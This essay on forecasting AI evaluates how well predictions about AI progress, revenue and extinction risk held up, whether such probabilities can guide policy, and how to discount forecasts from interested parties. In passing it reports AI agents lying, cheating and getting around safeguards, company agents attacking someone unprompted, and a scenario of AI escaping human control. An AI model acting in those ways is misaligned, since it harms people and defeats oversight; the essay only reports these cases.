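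There were reasons for the low estimates. One mathematician pointed out that Olympiad problems are meant for gifted students to solve in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take up a whole career. Others noticed that the institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and thought this ruled out 2027 whatever AI could do. They were predicting when the prize would be awarded as much as progress in the mathematics, so 0.81 exaggerates how wrong they were about AI.

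Todd notes that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the progress in mathematics in July 2025, and that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, called the forecast "pure fantasy".

### How close was AI 2027?

AI 2027 predicted faster progress than has occurred, but so far it is off by months. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a self-assessment from early 2026, estimated that real events were moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent in August, and Todd uses that range. At 65 percent, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months, and at 90 percent a little over 13.

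The figure depends a good deal on how the predictions are averaged. In the first grading, counting every prediction equally gave an average of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. The forecasters instead gave each category equal weight and reported the resulting lower figure, which was less flattering to them. The later range can't show that the world sped up by a particular amount, because some of the older predictions had been dropped by then.

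Money came in faster than in the AI 2027 scenario, but political changes came more slowly. In the scenario, the Chinese government has consolidated the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the leading American company has made itself secure against criminal syndicates. Neither had happened by August. The leading American company was also perhaps two months ahead of its American rivals at most, compared with three to nine months in the scenario.

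Their largest error was overestimating how much the public would care about AI. The AI Digest volunteers made the same mistake. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6 percent did.

Some of the correct predictions were easy. The forecasters concede that their passage on how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when they published it. The scenario's most important claims, that AI will take over AI research and then escape human control, are about dates that haven't arrived yet, and accuracy about 2025 and 2026 is only modest support for them.

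### Revenue, jobs and growth

Nearly everyone underestimated how much AI companies would earn. The volunteers expected revenue to slightly more than triple from the survey's figure of $4.7 billion, but actual revenue was nearly twice their forecast. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated figure for OpenAI. If they had started from the up-to-date total of $6.4 billion and expected it to triple, the fastest growth that many of them assumed, they would have forecast $19.2 billion, still well below the actual $30.4 billion. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for frontier companies may turn out too high.

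Forecasts of little change in the wider economy have done much better. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while", and most other forecasters agreed. GDP and total employment haven't visibly moved since. These forecasts deserve some credit, but less than a correct forecast of something surprising, because simply predicting no change also beat most people in the 2022 tournament.

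This result is also provisional. Amodei's May 2025 forecast that AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years remains open until 2030, as does the LEAP experts' median forecast that white-collar employment will grow by 2 percent by then. Epoch AI repeats a remark by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models are becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines expect, but more useful at the slower rate expected by people with long timelines. Revenue is a counterexample, because customers don't usually pay five times as much for something no more useful.

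### What company leaders promised

Todd's rule is that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it took six to 18 months. The table applies the same ratio, up to three times the stated wait, to four dated claims.

| Claim | Due by | Three times the wait | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | September 2026 | Missed. AI wrote most code at leading AI companies by June 2026 |
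| Hassabis, January 2025: close to solving a Millennium problem, within 12 to 18 months | July 2026 | July 2029 | OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026 |
| Altman, January 2025: AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | December 2025 | December 2027 | Missed, but coding agents took off in early 2026 |
| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than any one person around the end of 2025 | December 2025 | April 2029 | Missed |

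*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's public record of well-known predictions, grades the claims by Amodei, Altman and Musk as misses, though they missed by different amounts. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review on the forum LessWrong, is milder about Amodei's claim, judging that he was probably wrong about code but that the true share may have been quite high. Whether Amodei also breaks Todd's rule depends on whose code he meant. If he meant code at companies like his own, "most" by June 2026 may have been close to 90 percent, in which case his prediction took about 15 months to come true. If he meant all the code in the world, it still hasn't come true after 18 months, and the rule fails.

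The AI agents Altman forecast arrived a few months late in one profession, programming. A grading of AI 2027's predictions found that general-purpose agents struggled to find users in 2025. But Kokotajlo and colleagues note that Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026. Someone planning for mid-2026 would have done well to expect agents in programming but not in every office.

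Musk's dates are the hardest to defend. In 2022 he expected AGI by 2029, and Wadhwa and Marcus offered to bet against him in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (2022). In April 2024 he predicted AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2025, and that December he called this "increasingly likely". On 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.

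Two days later Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, complained that Musk had quietly moved the date back by two years and that journalists had let him. In April 2024 Musk put the event about 20 months away, and 28 months later he put it 16 months away, which is a delay of about two years. The two forecasts aren't quite the same, since the newer one leaves out physical work but covers every digital task. The 2024 forecast was wrong on its due date, though it looks less absurd now because AI has since surpassed the best mathematicians on some famous problems.

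In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus offered to bet against Musk's April 2024 forecast, and an investor raised the proposed stake to $10 million. Musk never replied to either of the bets Marcus offered him on superhuman AI, and he would have lost the one about 2025. Marcus was right to doubt Musk's forecast but wrong to doubt Schmidt's, and a reader who shared all his doubts would have been badly surprised by the autumn of 2026.

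Marcus also says Musk's forecasts of driverless cars have been far too optimistic for a decade. Todd's rule fails outright when a technology is promised within a year or two for ten years. It also fails in the other direction. In an interview published in September 2026, Altman said that a year earlier he hadn't thought OpenAI was on a short path to superintelligence, but now he thought it might be. If he meant it, progress had been faster than he expected.

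A more basic problem is that 18 months of evidence can test Todd's rule only on short promises, and he doesn't specify whether delays grow with the length of the promise. In March 2025 Anthropic wrote that it expected powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027", at most about 24 months away. If leaders are up to a year late regardless of the promise's length, the latest date is early 2028. If they take up to three times as long as promised, it is early 2031. Amodei's claim about code and Altman's claim about agents fit both versions, so a government can't yet tell from the record which one to plan for.

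Other forecasts cannot be scored yet either. Fortune (2025) reported Altman's view that AI would surpass any human in any specialty by 2030, and that Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, estimated AGI was ten years away.

### Who keeps the score

The Ledger's record for famous predictions is one hit in five. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own forecasts, has made 69, of which 33 (48 percent) were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists only forecasts that failed or are still open, so its success rate is zero by design. These rates differ mostly because of which forecasts the compilers chose and how bold those were. A forecaster can score 90 percent by making only safe predictions, which are uninformative. Quoting any of these rates as "the accuracy of AI forecasts" would therefore be misleading.

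How forecasts are graded can matter as much as which ones are selected. One of the Ledger's four misses is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, so people should stop training for the job. The Ledger grades it by the number of radiologists in the US, which rose by 17.3 percent. That is a fair test of his advice to students, but not of his forecast that AI would read scans better than doctors do, because employment can grow even while a machine takes over part of the work.

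*Situational Awareness*, a forum post with the same title as Aschenbrenner's essays, reviews his forecasts two years later and finds a similarly mixed record. It rates three of his eight main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one as clearly wrong. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade.

Many of the people grading forecasts have a stake in the results. Todd graded his own forecasts and had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. Epoch AI created FrontierMath, and it wrote its analysis of the volunteers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The AI Futures Project's home page lists the August grading of AI 2027 alongside proposals for regulating AI and Kokotajlo's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, where a reputation for accuracy is useful. Most of them published enough detail for others to check their grading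 and find the errors in Todd's rows.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that, in this contest between human and AI forecasters, the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term ones with plenty of data, and those needing long-range judgment are still pending. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it too has an interest in defending them, but the same limitation applies to every score in this comparison.

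The accuracy results can't show whether the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent or the AI experts' 3 percent is closer to the true risk of extinction from AI by 2100. Participants' accuracy so far was unrelated to their estimates of any long-term risk that FRI examined. A group that was wrong about the Olympiad could still be right about extinction, because whether AI can solve hard problems is a separate question from whether people can keep control of it.

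More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of superintelligence, will affirm by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and the domain experts gave it a 9 percent chance.

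## Should policy rest on these probabilities at all?

A government can't yet tell from the forecasting record whether to believe the superforecasters' 0.38 percent or the AI experts' 3 percent. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, advise governments to rely on neither. They don't mind academics or companies making such forecasts, but they object when governments use them to justify costly restrictions, such as limits on releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify.

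Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a probability has no authority by itself. If they announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. A forecaster can justify a probability with records of similar events, a theory that implies the number, or a reputation for good judgment. In their view, none of these can justify a probability of extinction caused by AI.

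### No similar cases and no theory

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20 percent, which an insurer can tolerate. For extinction by AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

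Their example of a useful theory concerns asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests, with some physics, give the impact energy at which dust would darken the sky long enough to destroy agriculture. AI forecasters have nothing comparable. Some have estimated how much computing power AGI needs by assuming that it needs as much as a human brain, but that doesn't address whether people could control it.

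People who take the danger seriously concede much of this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI's dangers, says there is no standard method for calculating p(doom). *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends tracing the steps from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely each scenario is. Critics could then dispute one step at a time, but someone would still have to guess the probability of steps that have never happened. The method also affects the answer. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates focused on the uncertainty in each step and got a best estimate of about 1.6 percent. The contest had worked with a range of 7 to 35 percent.

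### Can a good record vouch for a guess?

Without records or a theory, a forecaster has only judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. Their written reasons were mostly speculation, such as the idea that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

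They also claim that no one could tell from a forecaster's record that he exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probabilities, which are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. The first always states the true probability, while the second does the same but never goes below 1 percent. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to have a 95 percent chance that the first forecaster ranks higher on the Brier score.

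The trillion comes from an odd feature of the example, which is that the two forecast *different* events, so luck swamps the difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1 percent. Let ε be the second forecaster's minimum, 0.01. Averaged over all questions, the first forecaster's advantage is about ε³/3, and the variance of the difference between their scores is about ε⁴/3. The number of questions needed is then

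1.645² × (ε⁴/3) / (ε³/3)² ≈ 8.1/ε² ≈ 81,000

Only about 800 of these questions would concern events with a probability below 1 percent, so an organiser who asked only about such events would need roughly 800 questions, which is a lot but not impossible.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, defends probabilities partly because they show who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for test scores and economic effects, which people can check. Their conclusion about extinction still holds, because a forecaster who is good at judging the risk of floods or bank failures may be bad at judging AI.

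They suspect that estimates of extinction risk are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and because giving a high estimate can signal commitment to the cause. They deliberately leave out reasons why estimates might be too low, arguing that people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. But who carries that burden doesn't determine how large the risk is.

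### What does a government owe the people it restricts?

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who stops a company from releasing a model owes it an explanation based on more than a forecaster's good instincts.

This objection works against unexplained numbers, but less well against restrictions. When a company exposes people to a risk of death, they too can ask for a justification they could reasonably accept, and reasonable people can also reject the belief that advanced AI is safe enough. Governments already make drug companies show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, even when nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

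The essay also says that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk. As a commenter under the essay noticed, this is itself a forecast about an event with no reference class. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the same authors and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the reasons for this forecast. If only a few companies are allowed to build powerful models, many applications will share the same weaknesses, and few outside researchers will have the access that safety work requires. These are real drawbacks, but the essay can't show that they outweigh the danger of making powerful models widely available.

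By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan put their position less absolutely. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but they want a stronger justification when a government acts before any harm has appeared, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Their point about responsibility applies when a criminal misuses a company's model, but it is a weaker defense for a company whose own agents attack someone unprompted, as OpenAI's did in 2026.

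### When the decision depends on the number

How much an unreliable probability matters depends on the decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the standard formula for expected loss, which multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by the average loss if it happens. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and a precaution costs 1 unit and reduces the probability by a tenth of its value. If that probability is p without the precaution, the precaution saves on average

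p × 0.1 × 1,000 = 100p units

and is worth taking when p is above 1 percent.

| Probability of catastrophe | Average loss avoided | Worth 1 unit? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.4 units | No |
| 1% | 1 unit | Break-even |
| 5% | 5 units | Yes |
| 20% | 20 units | Yes |

Two officials who put the risk at 5 and 20 percent should both take the precaution, so their disagreement doesn't affect this decision. But officials who put it at 0.4 and 5 percent, close to the medians for superforecasters and surveyed researchers respectively, should make opposite decisions.

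Being unable to tell who is right doesn't make the risk small. An official who gave equal weight to the tournament's two groups would estimate the risk at about 1.7 percent and take the precaution. She would decline it only if she gave the superforecasters more than 76 percent of the weight. Even someone who is 80 percent sure that the risk is zero, and would otherwise put it at 5 percent, has an overall estimate of 1 percent, which is exactly the threshold.

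The 1 percent threshold comes entirely from the invented costs and benefits. If the precaution removed only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold would be 10 percent. The decision would then depend on whether the 5 or the 20 percent estimate was right, and choosing between 0.4 and 5 percent would not affect it. If the loss included everyone who might ever be born, it could be so large that almost any precaution would be justified. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. If the precaution made catastrophe more likely, as they expect of restrictions on AI, no probability would justify it.

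The example also assumes that the official can't wait and learn more, and that p is the risk without the precaution. Another commenter on their essay pointed out that this baseline risk is hard to define for AI. Companies make their systems controllable partly because customers want products that follow instructions, so it is unclear which work counts as precaution and which as ordinary development. A forecaster may also have given a low number because she expects governments to act. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend asking forecasters how the probability would change under different policies. The effect of a precaution matters as much in this calculation as the probability of catastrophe, but the well-known surveys don't include questions about it.

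### Is there an alternative to guessing?

Grace replies to critics of her survey that policy always rests on some guess about the future. A government is guessing about a technology's benefits and harms whether it rushes the technology or regulates it. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever makes the decision.

The threshold example supports Grace's first point. An official who refuses the precaution is acting as if the risk were below 1 percent, even without stating a number. That doesn't mean the survey's 5 percent should replace the official's guess, and Grace doesn't go that far. She says the better response to such figures is often urgent, more dedicated analysis of the problem.

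Her other argument is that the survey refutes the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. This holds even if every respondent's estimate is wrong, because the argument is about what they believe. Narayanan and Kapoor say that policymakers should ignore surveys that simply report researchers' combined estimates, but a minister who has heard that no researcher is worried needs to see such a survey.

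Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, disagrees with them about the danger but has more sympathy for their argument than most people who are as worried as she is. She compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they are true. Science's strict rules make it slow. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated how much warming carbon dioxide from human activity would cause, 94 years before the first report of the UN's climate panel. But the rules also help science produce evidence strong enough to convince people who started with different beliefs.

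Suppose one person puts the probability of a danger at 0.4 percent and another puts it at 5 percent. Evidence that is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't raises their estimates to 0.8 and 9.5 percent, still on opposite sides of the 1 percent threshold. Evidence that is a thousand times as likely raises them to 80 and 98 percent, and the two can agree on what to do.

Cotra thinks that if governments relaxed their standards of evidence, this would more likely lead to vaccine bans than to careful AI regulation. This is a guess too, but a sensible one, since everyone worried about some other danger would ask for the same exception. She also thinks that keeping the standards has "a serious chance of getting us killed", because AI changes faster than scientists can study it. Her example is a METR experiment in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow programmers down. When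 researchers tried to repeat it with newer tools, the design failed because participants dropped out or changed their tasks to avoid working without AI.

She hopes that rapid progress will also produce evidence quickly, since researchers have already recorded thousands of cases of AI agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) accepts subjective probabilities but asks assessors to state how strong the knowledge behind them is. Officials could do the same until there is stronger evidence, so that a figure from a 15-minute questionnaire would come with a warning that the knowledge behind it is weak.

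### Planning for many dates at once

The same problem arises with timelines, and a government can try to plan for the whole range of possible dates. The philosopher Toby Ord recommends this in *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, as the right response to lasting disagreement among experts. He is 80 percent confident that AI able to transform the world will arrive between 3 and 100 years after he wrote the essay, and his median estimate is 2038.

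Kokotajlo's distribution is also wide. The version Ord examined gives a 28 percent chance that AI matching top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive during the current US presidential term, 35 percent during the next, 13 percent during the one after that, and 24 percent later. An official who planned only for the next term because it is the most likely would probably be preparing for the wrong term.

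Ord warns officials not to treat a wide range of possible dates as permission to choose the one they like. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year can't carry on as if it won't. Governments also can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, because by then only crude responses may be possible. He wants them to prepare more for an early arrival than they do now, without abandoning slow projects such as founding a research field.

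Planning this way still requires probabilities. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect, and gives AI a 1 in 5 chance of transforming the world before then. That cuts the book's expected value to 80 percent of what it would otherwise be, so the book is still a better choice than a quick project with half its original value. If the chance were 3 in 5, the figure would be 40 percent, and the quick project would be better. A wide range of possible dates rules out planning for a single one, but it isn't enough to decide how to divide a budget.

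Some measures are cheap enough that the division hardly matters. Sarma and colleagues recommend building technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems, which would help whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. They compare this to military planning for a conflict over Taiwan, which goes ahead without agreement on how likely the conflict is. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to build such capacity now and avoid heavy rules until the need is clear. Their proposals include whistleblower protection and channels for reporting risks. Narayanan and Kapoor also support whistleblower protection and incident reporting, although they consider the danger much smaller.

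Both camps support transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, but Kapoor and Narayanan noted in May 2026 that the US federal government had taken no concrete action on any of them. Disagreement about p(doom) therefore can't be the main obstacle to these measures.

Preparation also takes time, and Sarma and colleagues admit that many of their measures may not be ready if AGI arrives within a few years. A prepared government still has to decide whether to restrict anything. They would base security restrictions mainly on what AI systems have demonstrably done, which relies less on forecasts. But they are wary of automatic triggers, because AI has already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy did not change dramatically.

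### Thresholds, priorities and disagreement

Setting a threshold for action demands the most from a probability. The existing estimates can support it only when the threshold lies far from all of them. A measure with the same effect as the earlier precaution, but a hundredth of the cost, has a threshold of 0.01 percent, far below both tournament medians. Suppose instead that a long halt in AI development costs 30 units and removes half the risk. Its threshold is

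30 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 6 percent

On the survey's broadest question about extinction or disempowerment, the researchers' median answer was 5 percent and their mean was about 16 percent. A decision about a halt that relied on this survey would depend on which average was used, so the survey is not a sound basis for justifying a halt or rejecting one.

Officials may not treat these probabilities as thresholds anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. In the example, a 15 percent probability would justify paying 15 times what the precaution costs.

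Ordering priorities is less demanding because it requires only comparisons. If the same people judge several dangers, a tendency to exaggerate them all may leave the order unchanged. The tournament's two groups, for example, both put AI first when dividing extra money, despite the eightfold gap between their estimates. This reasonably supports placing AI high among extinction risks, though the support is weaker if participants exaggerated AI in particular. The tournament left out job losses and the concentration of power, so its results can't be used to rank them against extinction.

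The evidence best supports using these forecasts to show that experts disagree, because that doesn't require their estimates to be accurate. For this purpose, the spread of answers is more informative than the median. Kauk reports that the middle 90 percent of 1,321 researchers' answers to that same question ran from 0 to 70 percent. When he put the question to language models, the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. An official who consults several chatbots could easily conclude that the experts broadly agree.

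## How much should a reader discount a forecast from an interested party?

An official facing such a wide spread of estimates must decide how much weight to give each one, and many of the best-known come from interested parties. A *discount* is the adjustment a reader makes for an author's likely bias and unreliability. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can help set the size of the discount, which depends on how likely the author was to make the statement if it is true and how likely if it is false.

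Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AGI will arrive within five years, and a company then announces that it will. The company has investors to win and staff to hire. The reader guesses that it would say this with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.8 if it were false. Her new belief is

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.33

or 33 percent, so the announcement has hardly changed her mind.

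Now suppose the same announcement comes from a critic who has said for years that AGI is far away. Making it would embarrass him, so he might do so with probability 0.3 if it were true and only 0.05 if it were false. Her belief now rises to 72 percent, because although the critic is less likely than the company to make the announcement even when AGI is near, he is six times as likely to make it when it's true as when it's false. For the company, this *likelihood ratio* is only about 1.1.

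On the same numbers, the company's silence would be more informative than its announcement. If it stopped predicting that AGI would arrive within five years, her belief would fall from 30 to about 18 percent. Readers can easily miss this evidence because companies don't usually announce that they have stopped making a forecast.

All four probabilities are guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. A reader who thinks the company would have a 0.4 probability of making the announcement if it were false, instead of 0.8, ends up at 49 percent instead of 33. People who disagree about whether AI companies' warnings are sincere or promotional are largely disagreeing about that probability.

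### Correcting a date

Most company forecasts give a date, which needs a slightly longer formula. Let m be the wait the reader expects before hearing the forecast, and s the standard deviation of her estimate, a measure of how uncertain she is. The company claims a wait of c years. She expects such claims to be b years too early on average, with a standard deviation of τ for her uncertainty about b, and random error with a standard deviation of σ on top. Her new estimate is

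m + w × (c + b − m), where w = s² / (s² + σ² + τ²)

She corrects the claim by adding b, then moves her own estimate a fraction w of the way towards the corrected claim. w is large when she knows little herself and small when the company is unreliable.

Suppose she expects to wait 12 years, with a standard deviation of 8, and the company says 3 years. She assumes the company's forecast is biased 4 years too short, with a standard deviation of 3, and that its random error has a standard deviation of 4. Adding 4 years corrects the claim to 7. The weight she gives it, w, is 64 / (64 + 16 + 9) ≈ 0.72, so her new estimate is about 8.4 years. The table shows how her estimate changes if she treats the same claim differently.

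| What the reader does with "3 years" | New estimate |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 12.0 years |
| Takes it at face value (no bias) | 4.8 years |
| Adds exactly 4 years for bias | 8.0 years |
| Adds 4 years, give or take 3 | 8.4 years |
| Adds 1 year, give or take 3 | 6.2 years |
| Adds 9 years, give or take 3 | 12.0 years |

The size of the bias she expects matters far more than her uncertainty about it. If she expected companies' forecasts to be more than 9 years too early, the claim would push her estimate beyond 12 years, because hearing "three years" from a company she expected to say "next year" is evidence for a later date.

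According to Todd's rule, company leaders' short-range promises come true only months late, so a 4-year allowance may be too large for a claim about the near future. There is no track record for claims about the next decade. The formula is also only a rough guide because it assumes bell-shaped uncertainty, which here gives a 7 percent chance that AGI has already arrived.

If five companies all say 3 years, the reader should be more confident than if one does, but not five times as confident. Random errors tend to cancel when she averages the claims, but a bias that all five share doesn't. The variance of the average of n claims, a measure of its unreliability, is

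σ² / n + τ²

For five companies, the variance is 16/5 + 9 = 12.2, compared with 25 for one company. Five sources with unrelated biases would have a variance of 5. The five companies are worth about two unrelated sources, and a hundred companies would be worth fewer than three. By the same calculation, the three executives whom the European Commission cited for its claim about human reasoning are worth about 1.7 unrelated sources. The true number is probably lower, since such executives read the same research and may make the same random errors too.

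### What happens when the speaker expects a discount?

This formula treats bias as constant, but a company can change its forecasts in response to how readers adjust them. If every reader adds four years, the company has a reason to take off another four.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes what a better-informed party can credibly tell a listener who has different interests and can't check the message. Economists call such messages *cheap talk*. Crawford and Sobel found that the informed party can credibly convey only a rough range, never an exact figure.

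Suppose a reader thinks AGI will come in the next 20 years, with every date equally likely, so her best estimate is 10 years. A company knows the true date and wants her to believe it is four years earlier. She can then sensibly believe only two messages, "within 18 years" and "later than that". If the true wait is exactly 18 years, the company would like her to believe 14. That is halfway between 9, the average of the first range, and 19, the average of the second, so the company doesn't mind which message it sends. If the wait is any shorter, it prefers the first message. Hearing "AGI is coming soon" should therefore change her estimate from 10 years to 9, even if the company gives a precise date. If the company wanted to shift her belief by five years or more, she could learn nothing from what it said.

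MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* set out the theory's two limiting cases. When both sides want exactly the same thing, the speaker can tell the whole truth and the listener can believe it. When one side's gain is always the other's loss, talk is worthless. A company's internal plan for when it will need more electricity is close to the first case, because the company loses money if its planners are wrong. A reader who can find out what a company has told its engineers or its landlord should usually trust that more than what it tells Congress.

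Cheap talk is an extreme assumption, because speakers sometimes suffer for false statements. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with the opposite extreme, in which speakers can hide information but can't falsify it, and places real situations between the two. A slogan in an interview is close to cheap talk, so a reader should barely respond to it. The correction formula suits a forecast that defines what it predicts, gives a date, and has an author who will suffer if it turns out wrong.

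Hiding information can mislead readers even when every published statement is honest. Suppose a company commissions ten independent, unbiased forecasts, which average 12 years with a standard deviation of 4. If it publishes only the earliest, readers will typically see a forecast of just under 6 years, even if the person who made it has no stake in the result.

People with nothing to sell can also have reasons to say something other than what they believe. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2012) combines bias, concern for reputation and competition for accuracy in one model. A forecaster who wants to look well informed may stay close to the consensus, since an unusual forecast can look like a mistake. Competition can instead push forecasters away from the consensus. Suppose ten forecasters compete for a prize that is split among those who name the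 right year for AGI. Nine have said 2030, and the tenth thinks 2030 has a 30 percent chance and 2034 a 10 percent chance. She can expect 3 percent of the prize if she says 2030, because she would split it ten ways, and 10 percent if she says 2034, so she names the year she thinks is less likely. Journalists who quote the most distinctive forecast reward the same behaviour.

### Do people discount enough in practice?

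Stock analysts are a good test because their incentives are well known and investors risk money on their advice. Analysts at brokerage firms advise investors to buy, hold or sell shares, and their employers earn more when the advice is to buy. An analyst is *affiliated* if their employer also helps the company they are rating to sell its securities.

In *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (2004), Malmendier and Shanthikumar examined 121,130 stock recommendations that analysts made between 1993 and 2002. Only 4.58 percent were "sell" or "strong sell". Affiliated analysts' recommendations were on average a quarter of a point more favourable, on a five-point scale, than those of other analysts. To see which investors believed the advice, they matched it to trades on the New York Stock Exchange, attributing trades below $20,000 to individuals and trades above $50,000 to institutions.

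The large traders discounted every recommendation by one level. They sold when analysts said "hold" and did not buy more than usual when analysts said "buy". They ignored even a "strong buy" if it came from an affiliated analyst. The small traders took the advice literally and did not distinguish between affiliated analysts and the rest. An investor who followed the recommendations exactly would have done worse than the market over every period that Malmendier and Shanthikumar examined.

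Small traders may not have known which analysts were affiliated, but they could see that analysts rarely said "sell". They also didn't favour brokerages that never helped companies sell securities, even though analysts there were the least biased. This suggests that people underestimate a bias even when it's easy to see. Readers of AI forecasts could copy the large traders by reading a company's "will" as "may" and giving its "may" almost no weight.

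Malmendier and Shanthikumar also point to earlier research which found that *changes* in a recommendation were informative even though its level was too high. A constant bias cancels out when a reader compares an old forecast with a new one. If a company whose forecasts are always four years too early moves its forecast from 2030 to 2028, the reader can ignore the four years and ask what the company learned. This works only if the company's motives haven't changed as well, so a forecast that moves closer a month before a share sale deserves more suspicion.

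It is often hard to tell whether a biased adviser is misleading people or is honestly too optimistic. To separate the two, *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2009) compares an analyst's recommendation with the earnings forecast that the same analyst issued at the same time. An analyst who believes in a company should be optimistic in both, while one who wants to attract small investors has reason to be optimistic mainly in the recommendation, which those investors follow most. Readers can try the same approach with AI companies, such as by comparing a chief executive's essays with what the company tells shareholders under threat of a lawsuit.

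### Why disclosure isn't enough

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict of interest can make things worse. People often propose disclosure as the remedy because they expect readers who know about a conflict to adjust for it.

Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment, in which 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. The estimators saw a jar of coins for about ten seconds, from about three feet away, and earned more the closer they came to its value. The advisers could examine the jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, and others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. The experimenters told some estimators about this conflict of interest but did not tell others. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

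| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate | Average size of error | Estimator's pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates, disclosed | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their suggestions by another $4. Cain gives two reasons: advisers expected estimators to discount their advice and tried to make up for it, and they felt morally free to exaggerate once the estimators "had been warned". Estimators did discount the advice by about $2.50 more, but this wasn't enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

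Cain acknowledges a flaw in the experiment. Students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them towards the truth. The average estimate in the last row is almost perfect, although the individual estimates were further off than in the other groups. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second study, with 261 people and real houses in Pittsburgh that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with an incentive to inflate the price suggested $236,000 when nobody disclosed the incentive, and $255,000 when they had to write out the disclosure by hand.

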